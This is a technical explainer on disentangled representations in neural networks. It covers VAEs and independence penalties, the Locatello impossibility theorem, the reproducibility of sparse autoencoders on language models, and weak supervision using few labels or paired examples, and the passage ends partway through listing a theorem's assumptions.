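# Supervised Disentanglement: Training Neural Networks So That Their Internal Variables Match Human Concepts

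## What does it mean for a network's internal variables to match human concepts?

Supervised disentanglement trains a neural network so that particular variables inside it correspond to particular concepts that people have named. A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by computing many intermediate numbers. Ordinary training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the examples, but it doesn't directly constrain the intermediate numbers, so they may not match anything people have a word for. One number may rise with the redness of an object, and also with its size and the brightness of the background. Supervised disentanglement uses labels that people or other models have attached to the examples to tie one variable to redness, another to size, and so on.

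People usually want a network's internal variables to match human concepts because a network can predict the world well in terms no person can understand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Someone who wants a fact from a model would like to look it up under its ordinary name. This is hard when nobody can check the fact by other means, which AI safety researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

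### Latent variables, encoders and decoders

Suppose we have a collection of pictures, each showing one ball against a grey background. The balls differ only in size and in colour, which ranges from blue to red. Each picture has 100 by 100 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 30,000 numbers, but two numbers, one for the ball's colour and one for its size, are enough to determine the whole picture.

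*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard view of such data, in which each observation is produced in two steps. First, something sets the values of the underlying factors of variation, here colour and size. Then a second process, here a camera or a graphics program, turns those values into an observation. In the simplest version, $x = g(z)$, where $z$ is the factors, $g$ is the second process and $x$ is the picture. The factors are called latent variables because they are part of the model of how the data arose, but the dataset records only $x$. The variables that a network computes from $x$ to try to recover $z$ are also called latent variables. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from the difference between the two, for example between the real colour of the ball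 and the network's variable for it.

An encoder is a network that maps a picture to values of latent variables, and a decoder is a network that maps those values back to a picture. If we train the two together to reproduce the original picture and pass only a few variables between them, those variables have to contain whatever the decoder needs. For the balls, that means colour and size in some form.

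The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), makes this code probabilistic. For each picture the encoder outputs a distribution over the latent variables (usually a mean and a spread for each), and the decoder works from a random draw out of that distribution. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

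The first term is high when the decoder gives high probability to the original picture. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ differs from a prior $p(z)$ chosen in advance, often an independent bell curve for each variable. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the whole expression never exceeds the log-probability that the model gives to the picture, so raising the expression raises a lower bound on that log-probability.

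Neither term refers specifically to colour or size. A VAE can rebuild the pictures with one variable for colour and another for size, or with one for colour plus size and another for colour minus size. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot in general determine which pair of variables the VAE uses.

### One factor, one variable

Researchers call the plus-and-minus arrangement entangled. In a disentangled representation, a change in one factor changes one variable. That is the intuition, at least: Locatello and colleagues note that no single formal definition has won wide acceptance. A strict version, which Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, spell out, asks for a one-to-one relation between factors and variables but leaves their order and scale free:

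$$\hat z_j = s_j\, z_{\pi(j)}.$$

Here $\hat z_j$ is the network's $j$-th variable, $\pi$ is a reordering that gives each variable a factor of its own, and $s_j$ is any number except zero. For the balls, a network whose two variables are $-3\times$size and $2\times$colour passes. A network whose variables are colour + size and colour − size fails because each variable mixes the two factors, even though both factors can be recovered by adding, subtracting and halving. So a network can be entangled without losing any information about the factors.

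*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) also gives a looser version, in which each variable may be any invertible function of its one factor. Theorists call the factors identifiable when the available data are enough to recover them up to a stated ambiguity of this kind.

These definitions compare the network's variables with the factors that produced the data, which are not always human concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a ripe apple. Most people know nothing about the biological processes that cause its appearance, but they have a word for its red color. Joshi and colleagues describe a different mismatch, using a resistor heated by the current flowing through it. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage all have names and can be measured, but two physical laws relate them, so only two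 of the four can vary freely. A representation that holds just temperature and current is complete, and one that lists all four is also correct. The choice between them depends on the intended use and cannot be made by inspecting the representation alone.

### Separation, meaning and use

The claim that a network "has a variable for size" can mean three different things. It can mean that the variable responds to size and not to colour (separation), that a person can read its values as sizes (meaning), or that the network uses it to compute its output (use). To distinguish these, suppose the network has to predict from a picture whether a ball would fit through a hole of a certain width. The right answer depends only on the ball's size.

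Separation can hold without meaning. Suppose one variable responds only to colour and another only to size, but the colour variable runs along its scale in scrambled order, so that blue gives 0.7, purple 0.1 and red 0.4. A person who reads 0.4 has no way to guess "red", or to work out what a slightly redder ball would give. Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each human concept, who watches the network's variables while turning them. If turning the size knob moves one variable in a way that makes sense, the person can transfer the name "size" to that variable. They argue that this works only if each variable responds to a single factor and the response is monotone, meaning that turning the knob up always moves the variable in the same direction, at least on average. Both conditions together make what they call alignment. They prove that the single-factor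 condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which makes alignment the stricter requirement, as *GlanceNets* (2022) had already argued. (A cruder way to lose meaning is to swap the names on two perfectly separated variables.)

The reverse failure, in which a variable matches its labels but also carries information about another concept, is harder to notice. Suppose a size variable is 1.00 for a small blue ball, 1.05 for a small red one, 2.00 for a large blue one and 2.05 for a large red one. It always separates small from large, but it also differs slightly with colour. Marconato and colleagues describe a case of this kind with dSprites, a standard set of computer-drawn white shapes on black. A network learns variables for shape and size from full labels, and then its weights stay fixed. A second predictor, given only those two variables, learns to tell whether the shape is closer to the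 top-right or the bottom-left corner. It beats chance, so the variables must carry some information about position. Such a variable still means size if agreement with the labels is enough, but not under Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment, which includes separation. Anyone who checks a named variable only against its labels is using the weaker standard, perhaps without intending to.

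Whether a network uses a variable is independent of whether that variable is separate from the others and correctly named. A network could contain a clean, correctly named size variable and still compute whether a ball fits the hole directly from the pixels. We can test for this by intervening: we show the network a small ball and manually set the size variable to the value for a large one. If the answer is still "fits", the variable plays no part in it. In an ordinary network, the output does depend on the internal variables, but these are mixed and unnamed. Concept bottleneck models predict named concepts and compute the output from those predictions alone, so the output depends on the named variables by design. This doesn't guarantee that the variables are separate. If the size variable also carries colour, the output can come to depend on colour through a variable named "size".

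### Two scores for separation

Researchers have proposed many numerical scores for disentanglement. Two common ones are the mutual information gap and the DCI score, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the balls come in two colours and two sizes, with all four combinations equally common, and each property is written as +1 or −1. The clean code has one variable for colour and one for size. The mixed code has $a$ = colour + size and $b$ = colour − size.

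Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) defined the mutual information gap in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor, the gap is the information carried by the most informative variable minus that carried by the second most informative variable, divided by the factor's entropy (the most information a variable could carry about it). The score is the average gap over all factors. In the clean code, one variable carries the full bit about colour and the other carries nothing, so the gap is 1. In the mixed code, $a$ is +2 or −2 half of the time, which determines the colour, and 0 the other half, when both colours are equally likely. Both $a$ and, by the same reasoning, $b$ therefore carry half a bit about colour, so the gap is 0. Each code has the same gap for size as for colour.

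The DCI score takes its name from disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, Eastwood and colleagues train a simple predictor to recover each factor from the variables, and record how heavily it relies on each variable for each factor. Informativeness is the predictor's accuracy. Disentanglement is 1 for a variable that matters to only one factor and 0 for a variable that matters equally to all factors. Completeness is 1 for a factor predicted from a single variable and 0 for a factor that relies equally on all variables. On the mixed code, the predictor learns that colour is $(a+b)/2$ and size is $(a-b)/2$, so informativeness is perfect, but disentanglement and completeness are both 0.

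Calculating either score requires the true colour and size of every ball used, so researchers mostly report the scores on synthetic pictures, where a graphics program set these factors. Nobody has a full list of the factors behind photographs or ordinary text.

Both metrics also measure little besides separation. Any invertible relation between a factor and a variable gives the maximum mutual information, so the scrambled colour variable, with blue at 0.7 and red at 0.4, would get a perfect mutual information gap. Neither calculation includes the network's output, so neither measures how the network uses its variables. *GlanceNets* uses DCI with a linear predictor as an indirect measure of alignment, which partly works because a linear predictor cannot undo a scramble.

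The scores can mislead even as measures of separation. Joshi and colleagues tested them on encoders built from formulas, some disentangled and some entangled, so that any wrong score was due to the score itself and not to training. For one kind of entangled encoder, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of variables increased from 1.5 times to 10 times the number of factors, even though the encoder had not become less entangled. Another popular score, the mean correlation coefficient, matches each factor with a variable that correlates closely with it. It was close to 1 for entangled encoders when the factors were strongly correlated with each other. Joshi and colleagues leave open how often these problems occur with trained encoders. But a language model's internal state usually has far more variables than there are labelled concepts, so inflation from surplus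 variables is a real concern there.

### Building concepts in, or looking for them afterwards

Much of the work on finding concepts in networks searches a model that has already been trained. One tool is the probe, a small, usually linear classifier that learns to predict a labelled concept from the model's internal state. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to reconstruct the internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People then examine which inputs activate each direction, or feature.

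A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also reports a warning that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses. A powerful enough probe could even read the size of the ball from the raw pixels, with no network in between, so its success on a network's internal state would be weak evidence about the network.

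In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much the separation of concepts in a trained model helps people control it. They used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and sentences from an artificial grammar, each with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. The sparse autoencoders scored high on DCI disentanglement, meaning that most features responded to only one concept. But completeness was low, and a probe for a concept generally kept improving until it used about ten features.

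Then they took the feature that best tracked each concept, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and measured which concepts changed in the model's final layer. The intended concept changed, but so did unrelated ones. The ratio of the intended change to the sum of the unrelated changes averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. The test was narrow, with only four concepts and artificial sentences, and five times the maximum is a large intervention. Still, good separation scores did not predict selective control even in this simple setting.

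In supervised disentanglement, designers choose the concepts first and train the network with a variable for each, rather than relying on a finished model to contain one. They can guarantee that the network uses these variables by routing its output through them. Marconato and colleagues see this as a way to avoid the main weakness of explanations extracted after training, which is that they may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. However, someone has to pick the concepts and label examples of them before training, whereas a probe or a sparse autoencoder works on a model that already exists. Even full labels do not guarantee a clean variable, as the dSprites case shows.

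Labels also help in a search. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, the probes, which used concept labels, tracked the concepts considerably better than the sparse autoencoders did, until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. The researchers recommend a supervised method for anyone who knows in advance which concepts to look for.

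## Can a network find human concepts without labels?

Labelling takes work, and for many kinds of data nobody has a list of factors to label. So in 2017 and 2018 several research groups changed the VAE's training objective, hoping the network would learn to separate the factors from unlabelled pictures. Their methods all encourage variables that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another.

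### Rewarding independence

Higgins and colleagues made the simplest change in 2017. Their beta-VAE multiplies the Kullback–Leibler term of the VAE objective by a number $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The effect is easier to see after averaging that term over the whole dataset. As Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, explain, the average splits into two parts:

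$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)\right] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the information that the variables carry about the picture, and $q(z)$ is the distribution of the variables pooled over all pictures. The variables are independent under the prior $p(z)$, so a larger $\beta$ pushes $q(z)$ towards independence. A larger $\beta$ also penalises $I(x;z)$ more, so when $\beta$ is large the network has to leave out some detail.

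Kim and Mnih argued in 2018 that limiting the information is neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts a penalty on dependence alone:

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

The divergence in this penalty is called the total correlation, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Beta-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the mutual information gap, penalises the same quantity but estimates it differently. FactorVAE trains a second network to tell real codes from codes in which each variable has been shuffled separately across pictures, while beta-TCVAE uses a quicker but biased formula.

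In the earlier example, the balls come in two colours and two sizes, with each property written as +1 or −1. The variables in the mixed code, $a$ = colour + size and $b$ = colour − size, are uncorrelated but not independent, because $b$ must be 0 whenever $a$ is +2 or −2. Each variable has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the pair has 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit, compared with 0 for the clean code. The penalty therefore picks out the clean code here. People expected this to work more generally because, if colour and size vary independently in the world, then independent variables that explain the pictures ought to be colour and size.

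But another code also has no total correlation. Its first variable is colour and its second is colour × size. Each variable is +1 half the time, the two are independent, and together they determine the picture. In this code, changing a ball's colour flips both variables.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that continuous factors have the same problem in a worse form. Suppose that $d$ factors, with $d$ at least 2, vary independently, so that their joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the set of possible factor values onto itself with these two properties:

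- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.
- $\partial f_i(u)/\partial u_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$ at almost every point $u$, so a small change in any old factor changes every new variable.

To see how such a map can exist, suppose that the colour and size of the balls each range from 0 to 1 and that every combination is equally common. The balls then fill a unit square evenly. Simply rotating the square mixes colour with size, but it also gives the game away, because the corners of the rotated square stick out of the original one. A cloud of points whose two coordinates follow independent standard bell curves doesn't have this problem. Its density is proportional to $e^{-(y_1^2+y_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud looks the same after any rotation and its coordinates are still independent. The proof turns the square into such a cloud, rotates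 the cloud, and turns it back into a square:

1. Replace each coordinate $u$ by $y = \Phi^{-1}(u)$, where $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is at most $y$.
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which sends $(y_1, y_2)$ to $\left(\frac{y_1-y_2}{\sqrt2}, \frac{y_1+y_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$.
3. Apply $\Phi$ to each coordinate, which brings it back to the range from 0 to 1.

| Colour and size | Bell-curve values | After rotation | New variables |
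|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |

A ball with colour 0.5 and size 0.5 also has a value of 0.5 for both new variables. If only its colour changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, both new variables rise to about 0.82. If only its size changes by the same amount, one new variable falls to about 0.18 and the other rises to about 0.82. Yet across all the balls, the new variables fill the unit square as evenly as colour and size did.

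The general proof needs one more step at each end. For factors that aren't uniform, let $F$ replace each factor value by the probability of getting that value or a lower one, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1. The full map is then

$$f(z) = F^{-1}\big(\Phi(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z)))\big),$$

where $A$ is a rotation or reflection matrix. $F$ and $\Phi$ act on each coordinate separately, so by the chain rule $\partial f_i/\partial u_j$ is the matrix entry $A_{ij}$ multiplied by slopes that aren't zero. The map therefore mixes everything with everything as long as $A$ has no zero entries. Locatello and colleagues get an endless supply of such matrices from the formula $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. Its first entry is $\sqrt\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5, its other entries are equal, and each $\alpha$ gives a different matrix.

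The camera $x = g(z)$ turns colour and size into a picture. A second camera could receive the new variables, convert them back into colour and size with $f^{-1}$, and then do what the first one does. Both cameras produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a learner that has only the pictures must return the same variables in both cases. If those variables match colour and size, they are completely entangled with the second camera's inputs. More data wouldn't help, and neither would a penalty on total correlation, which is zero for both pairs of variables.

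Nothing in the pictures makes colour and size the right pair. Most people would call them the obvious choice because of a preference they already have. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement needs two kinds of inductive bias: the learning method has to favour some solutions over others, and the data have to be of a kind for which the favoured solutions are the true ones.

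The basic difficulty was known long before the 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues. Independent component analysis tries to recover independent signals from recordings that mix them. If the mixing is linear and at most one signal follows a bell curve, the signals are identifiable. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that they generally aren't when the mixing is nonlinear, and the review *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) traces the 2019 result back to their work. By their own account, Locatello and colleagues added an explicit recipe for variables that are completely entangled with the originals, including for distributions such as the uniform one that a plain rotation would change.

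### Twelve thousand models

A theorem about all conceivable data might not matter much for the data people have. To test this, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods (beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE), six penalty strengths per method, and seven datasets of simple pictures with known factors. They trained each combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the random numbers used in training, such as the network's starting weights. All the networks had the same architecture, with ten latent variables.

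On average, the choice of method alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a model with a bad penalty strength and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to recognise the lucky runs without labels. They checked quantities that can be computed from unlabelled data, such as the reconstruction error and the total correlation, and found no consistent relation with disentanglement. They also tested whether good settings could be reused, by taking the setting that scored best with one seed, training it with another seed, and comparing the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset and with the same disentanglement score, the reused setting did at least as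 well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different as well. So a researcher with only unlabelled data could train a well-disentangled model and not know which one it was.

The penalties apply to random draws from the encoder's distribution, but people usually use its mean as the representation. As the penalty grew, total correlation, which measures dependence among the variables, generally fell for the draws but rose for the means. Only the version of DIP-VAE whose objective constrains the means directly avoided this rise.

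The study didn't find much practical benefit from disentanglement either. Locatello and colleagues tested the claim that a disentangled representation should let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to recover the true factors and divided their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably improve this ratio. This is weak evidence against a practical benefit, because few of the models were well disentangled and the study didn't test interpretability or fairness.

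In 2020, Locatello and colleagues extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. The methods and pictures are now dated, but choosing a good training run without labels is a problem again with language models.

### Assumptions that rule out the second camera

The theorem rules out a method that works for every process that could have produced the data, but it leaves open whether some method works for the processes that actually occur. The second camera has to convert its inputs with $f^{-1}$ before drawing anything, which ordinary cameras don't do, so a learner biased towards ordinary cameras could find colour and size from their pictures. The theorem also covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors, which are common among human concepts. Researchers have mainly responded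 by looking for an assumption that rules out the second camera and is still plausible for real data, or by using weak supervision, which adds a little information about the factors.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that the factors influence the picture in perpendicular directions. A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. A slight change of colour alters the pixels inside the ball, and a slight change of size alters a thin ring at its edge. These changes hardly share any pixels, so their directions are nearly perpendicular. The paper proves that if the directions are exactly perpendicular everywhere, independent factors are identifiable so long as at most one follows a bell curve. The limit on bell-curve factors makes sense because, for them, the map $f$ can be a rotation, which can leave perpendicular directions perpendicular.

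The paper describes this as a direct challenge to the impossibility result, which overstates it. The 2019 theorem is still true, and its second camera will generally violate an assumption that the new theorem adds. The paper does explain well why VAEs often separate factors in synthetic pictures, because VAEs tend to enforce this kind of perpendicularity and many synthetic datasets have it. Other data may not have it. For example, the brightness of a lamp and the lightness of a ball's paint change many of the same pixels in much the same way.

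*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) aims to recover only the interval a factor falls in, such as "small", "medium" or "large", rather than its exact value. The paper drops the assumption that the factors are independent and allows any smooth, invertible map from factors to pictures. It does require the density to jump at fixed values of a factor, whatever values the other factors take. Suppose a factory makes many balls just under 10 centimetres wide and very few just over, whatever their colour. A smooth map can move or bend this boundary but can't remove it, so the boundary still marks two size classes in the pictures. Latent quantization builds a related bias into a network by allowing each latent variable only a few values. The proof supports the general idea, but it doesn't cover factors whose density changes only gradually.

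The most important assumption for language models is sparsity, which means that only a few of many possible features are active in any one example. Sparsity makes most rotations easy to detect. For example, rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two active features instead of one. The decoder of a sparse autoencoder is also linear, so it can't compensate for a curved map like $f$. The 2019 theorem doesn't apply directly to such a network, and other theorems show that sparse features can be recovered without labels under certain conditions.

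*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a uniqueness result from the older mathematics of sparse dictionaries. The result applies to internal states of the form $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the dictionary's directions and at most $k$ entries of $z$ are nonzero. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if different choices of such a $z$ always give different states. If two dictionaries both satisfy this condition and both reproduce a rich enough set of states exactly, they are the same up to the order and scale of their directions. In a synthetic test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, a TopK sparse autoencoder (which keeps only the $k$ largest activations) matched the true features with an average correlation of 0.97. A standard sparse autoencoder, which only penalises activity, reached 0.63.

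The theorem is hard to apply to a real model. Its "rich enough" set contains $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes for a dictionary of $n$ features. With 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, the number of codes has more than 360 digits. Far fewer codes may be enough, but nobody can use the theorem to show that a given dictionary must be unique. The spark condition is also difficult to check, since computing a dictionary's spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes.

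### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

Whether sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features is therefore mostly an empirical question, and a simple test is to train one twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the language model Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They differed only in the seed for their starting weights. The researchers matched features between the two autoencoders to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B.

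Some of the other features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict quite well from that description when it would be active, but the other autoencoder had no similar feature. Across nine runs with different seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one run. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Standard autoencoders were more consistent than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the opposite in their synthetic test, so it is not yet clear which design is generally more reproducible.

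Song and colleagues are more optimistic about real models too, and report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders. This is an average similarity between paired features, which can be high even if many individual features have no close match. It also doesn't measure which features are active when. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both the similarity and which features were active on Pythia-160M. Their TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, close to Song and colleagues' figure. But when two autoencoders processed the same token, the features active in both made up only about 40% of those active in either, so using them to identify the concepts present would often give different results.

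This paper shares an author, Francesco Locatello, with the 2019 theorem and compares the two situations. Its own impossibility theorem shows that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. So a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable feature activations.

The result that most resembles the 2019 theorem is in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. As a group, though, the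 unstable features covered much the same part of the model's internal space in every run. The seed seems to determine which axes the autoencoder uses within that region.

To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 crowded into one plane. New runs recovered the 80 almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. This instability is similar to the free choice of rotation in the 2019 proof, but it affects only some of the features. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The unstable features were also the less important part of the dictionary. They often responded to word fragments, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones.

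Sparse autoencoders also bring back the old problem of recognising a good run. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores show when an autoencoder has found the right features. They first made synthetic data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%.

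Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping every writing direction close to its random starting point. These constrained autoencoders explained less variance than ordinary ones (0.79 against 0.85), but scored about the same on how well a language model could describe their features (0.88 against 0.90) and on targeted edits of Gemma's factual knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). A user who relied on those last two scores would have trouble telling a learned dictionary from a mostly random one.

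Reconstruction quality is also a poor guide to the features because two autoencoders can reconstruct about equally well even when most of their features don't closely match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, training on 50 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as the reference, but only 29% of the features closely matched the reference's. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but only 2% of the features matched.

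In both settings, different internal variables serve the training objective about equally well, and which ones the network learns depends on chance. The causes are partly different. The 2019 theorem holds even with unlimited data and perfect training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between sparse autoencoders to training that settles into one of many local optima, which better methods might avoid. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries and readings become nearly unique if the reconstruction is accurate, features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions, and the data contain varied enough combinations of features. On synthetic data, a redesigned autoencoder reached 99.7% agreement about which features were active. On Pythia-160M, the same design reached only 38%, slightly less than the ordinary TopK version, while a simpler change that allowed negative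 activations raised agreement to 63%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation now limits the redesigned version.

Better training could therefore make sparse autoencoders much more consistent, but a consistent feature isn't necessarily a human concept. Two autoencoders can learn the same direction even if no person has a word for it, and someone still has to work out what it responds to. The descriptions people attach afterwards aren't a reliable check. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran their test on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly.

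## How much supervision is enough to separate the factors?

The impossibility theorem covers a learner that has only single pictures from one fixed source, and a little extra information about the factors can be enough to get around it. Researchers have tried several kinds of information, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive per example:

| Information | Example with the balls | What it takes |
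|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | The factory that made each ball | Often nothing, because the data already include it |
| Unlabelled pairs | Two video frames between which only some factors changed | Filming instead of taking single pictures |
| Pairs for a known factor | Two balls of the same colour | A judgement about one factor |
| Rankings | Which of two balls is larger | A comparison on one factor |
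| Full labels | The colour and size of a ball | A judgement about every factor |
| Interventions | Balls that someone has repainted | Control over the objects themselves |

The total cost also depends on how many examples a method needs, and this varies a lot.

### A hundred labelled pictures

Labelling every factor in a picture takes a lot of work, but Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* that 100 labelled pictures can help a lot in separating the factors. They trained more than 52,000 models on four sets of simple pictures, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples. A hundred examples made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of the pictures, depending on the dataset.

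In one set of experiments, Locatello and colleagues trained models without labels and used labels only to choose among the finished models. The mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement, calculated from just 100 labelled pictures, ranked the models in much the same order as scores calculated from 10,000. So a hundred labels are enough to identify the lucky runs, which researchers couldn't do with unlabelled data. Some researchers had already been picking good runs by looking at the pictures a model produced. Locatello and colleagues argue that this is also supervision and should be reported as such.

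In the other experiments, the labels also took part in training. The researchers added a penalty to the VAE objective for labelled pictures:

$$R_s = -\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[z_i\log\sigma(r_i) + (1-z_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $z_i$ is the label for factor $i$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, $r_i$ is the network's $i$-th variable, and $\sigma$ maps $r_i$ into the same range. The penalty is smallest when $\sigma(r_i)$ equals $z_i$. Since variable $i$ is always trained on factor $i$, we also know which factor each variable is meant to represent.

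With 100 labels (90 for training and 10 for choosing among runs), this approach beat using labels only to choose among runs in 70.5% of comparisons across datasets and scores. The unlabelled pictures still contributed a good deal, since a network trained on the labelled pictures alone did worse than the methods that used both.

The labels didn't have to be precise. Training with 100 labels still beat selection in 64.8% of comparisons when the researchers rounded every factor to at most five values, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. Leaving factors out did more harm. When each set of labels covered only two randomly chosen factors, training was no better than selection with 100 labels, but won 62.6% of comparisons with 1,000. Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling more factors coarsely instead of fewer factors precisely. That advice is hard to follow for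 photographs or text, where nobody can list all the factors, so the experiment with partial labels is probably the most relevant to real data.

### Pairs that share a factor

A pair of pictures can help even if nobody knows the value of any factor. In two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, for example, some joints have moved and others haven't. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) studied pairs for which the learner knows only which attribute changed, and warned that there is no general guarantee that a model will separate all the factors. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved a guarantee for pairs in which the learner doesn't know which factors changed.

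The ball example shows why pairs help. Suppose two pictures show balls of size 0.5, one with colour 0.5 and the other with colour 0.9. The rotated code from the impossibility proof gives the first ball the values (0.5, 0.5) and the second (0.82, 0.82), so both variables change. Single pictures can't rule out this code, but a learner that knows each pair shares one factor can require one of its variables to stay the same within each pair. This requirement rules out the rotated code and still allows a code with separate variables for colour and size.

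The same requirement rules out every other smooth mixture of the two factors:

1. Consider all the pairs that differ only in colour. One variable has to stay the same within every such pair (smoothness prevents the two variables from taking turns), so it can't depend on colour and must track size alone.
2. Some variable must likewise stay the same within every pair that differs only in size.
3. This can't be the variable from step 1, because that variable would then be constant, and the other one would have to encode both colour and size. No smooth invertible map can do that. So the other variable tracks colour alone.

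The general theorem supposes that something draws values for $d$ factors, makes the first picture from them, keeps a random set $S$ of the factors, and draws new values for the other $k$ to make the second picture. It assumes that

- the factors are independent and continuous,
- the map from factors to pictures is smooth and has a smooth inverse,
- the learner knows $k$, which is the same for every pair, and
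- for each factor, two random draws of $S$ have some chance of overlapping in that factor alone.

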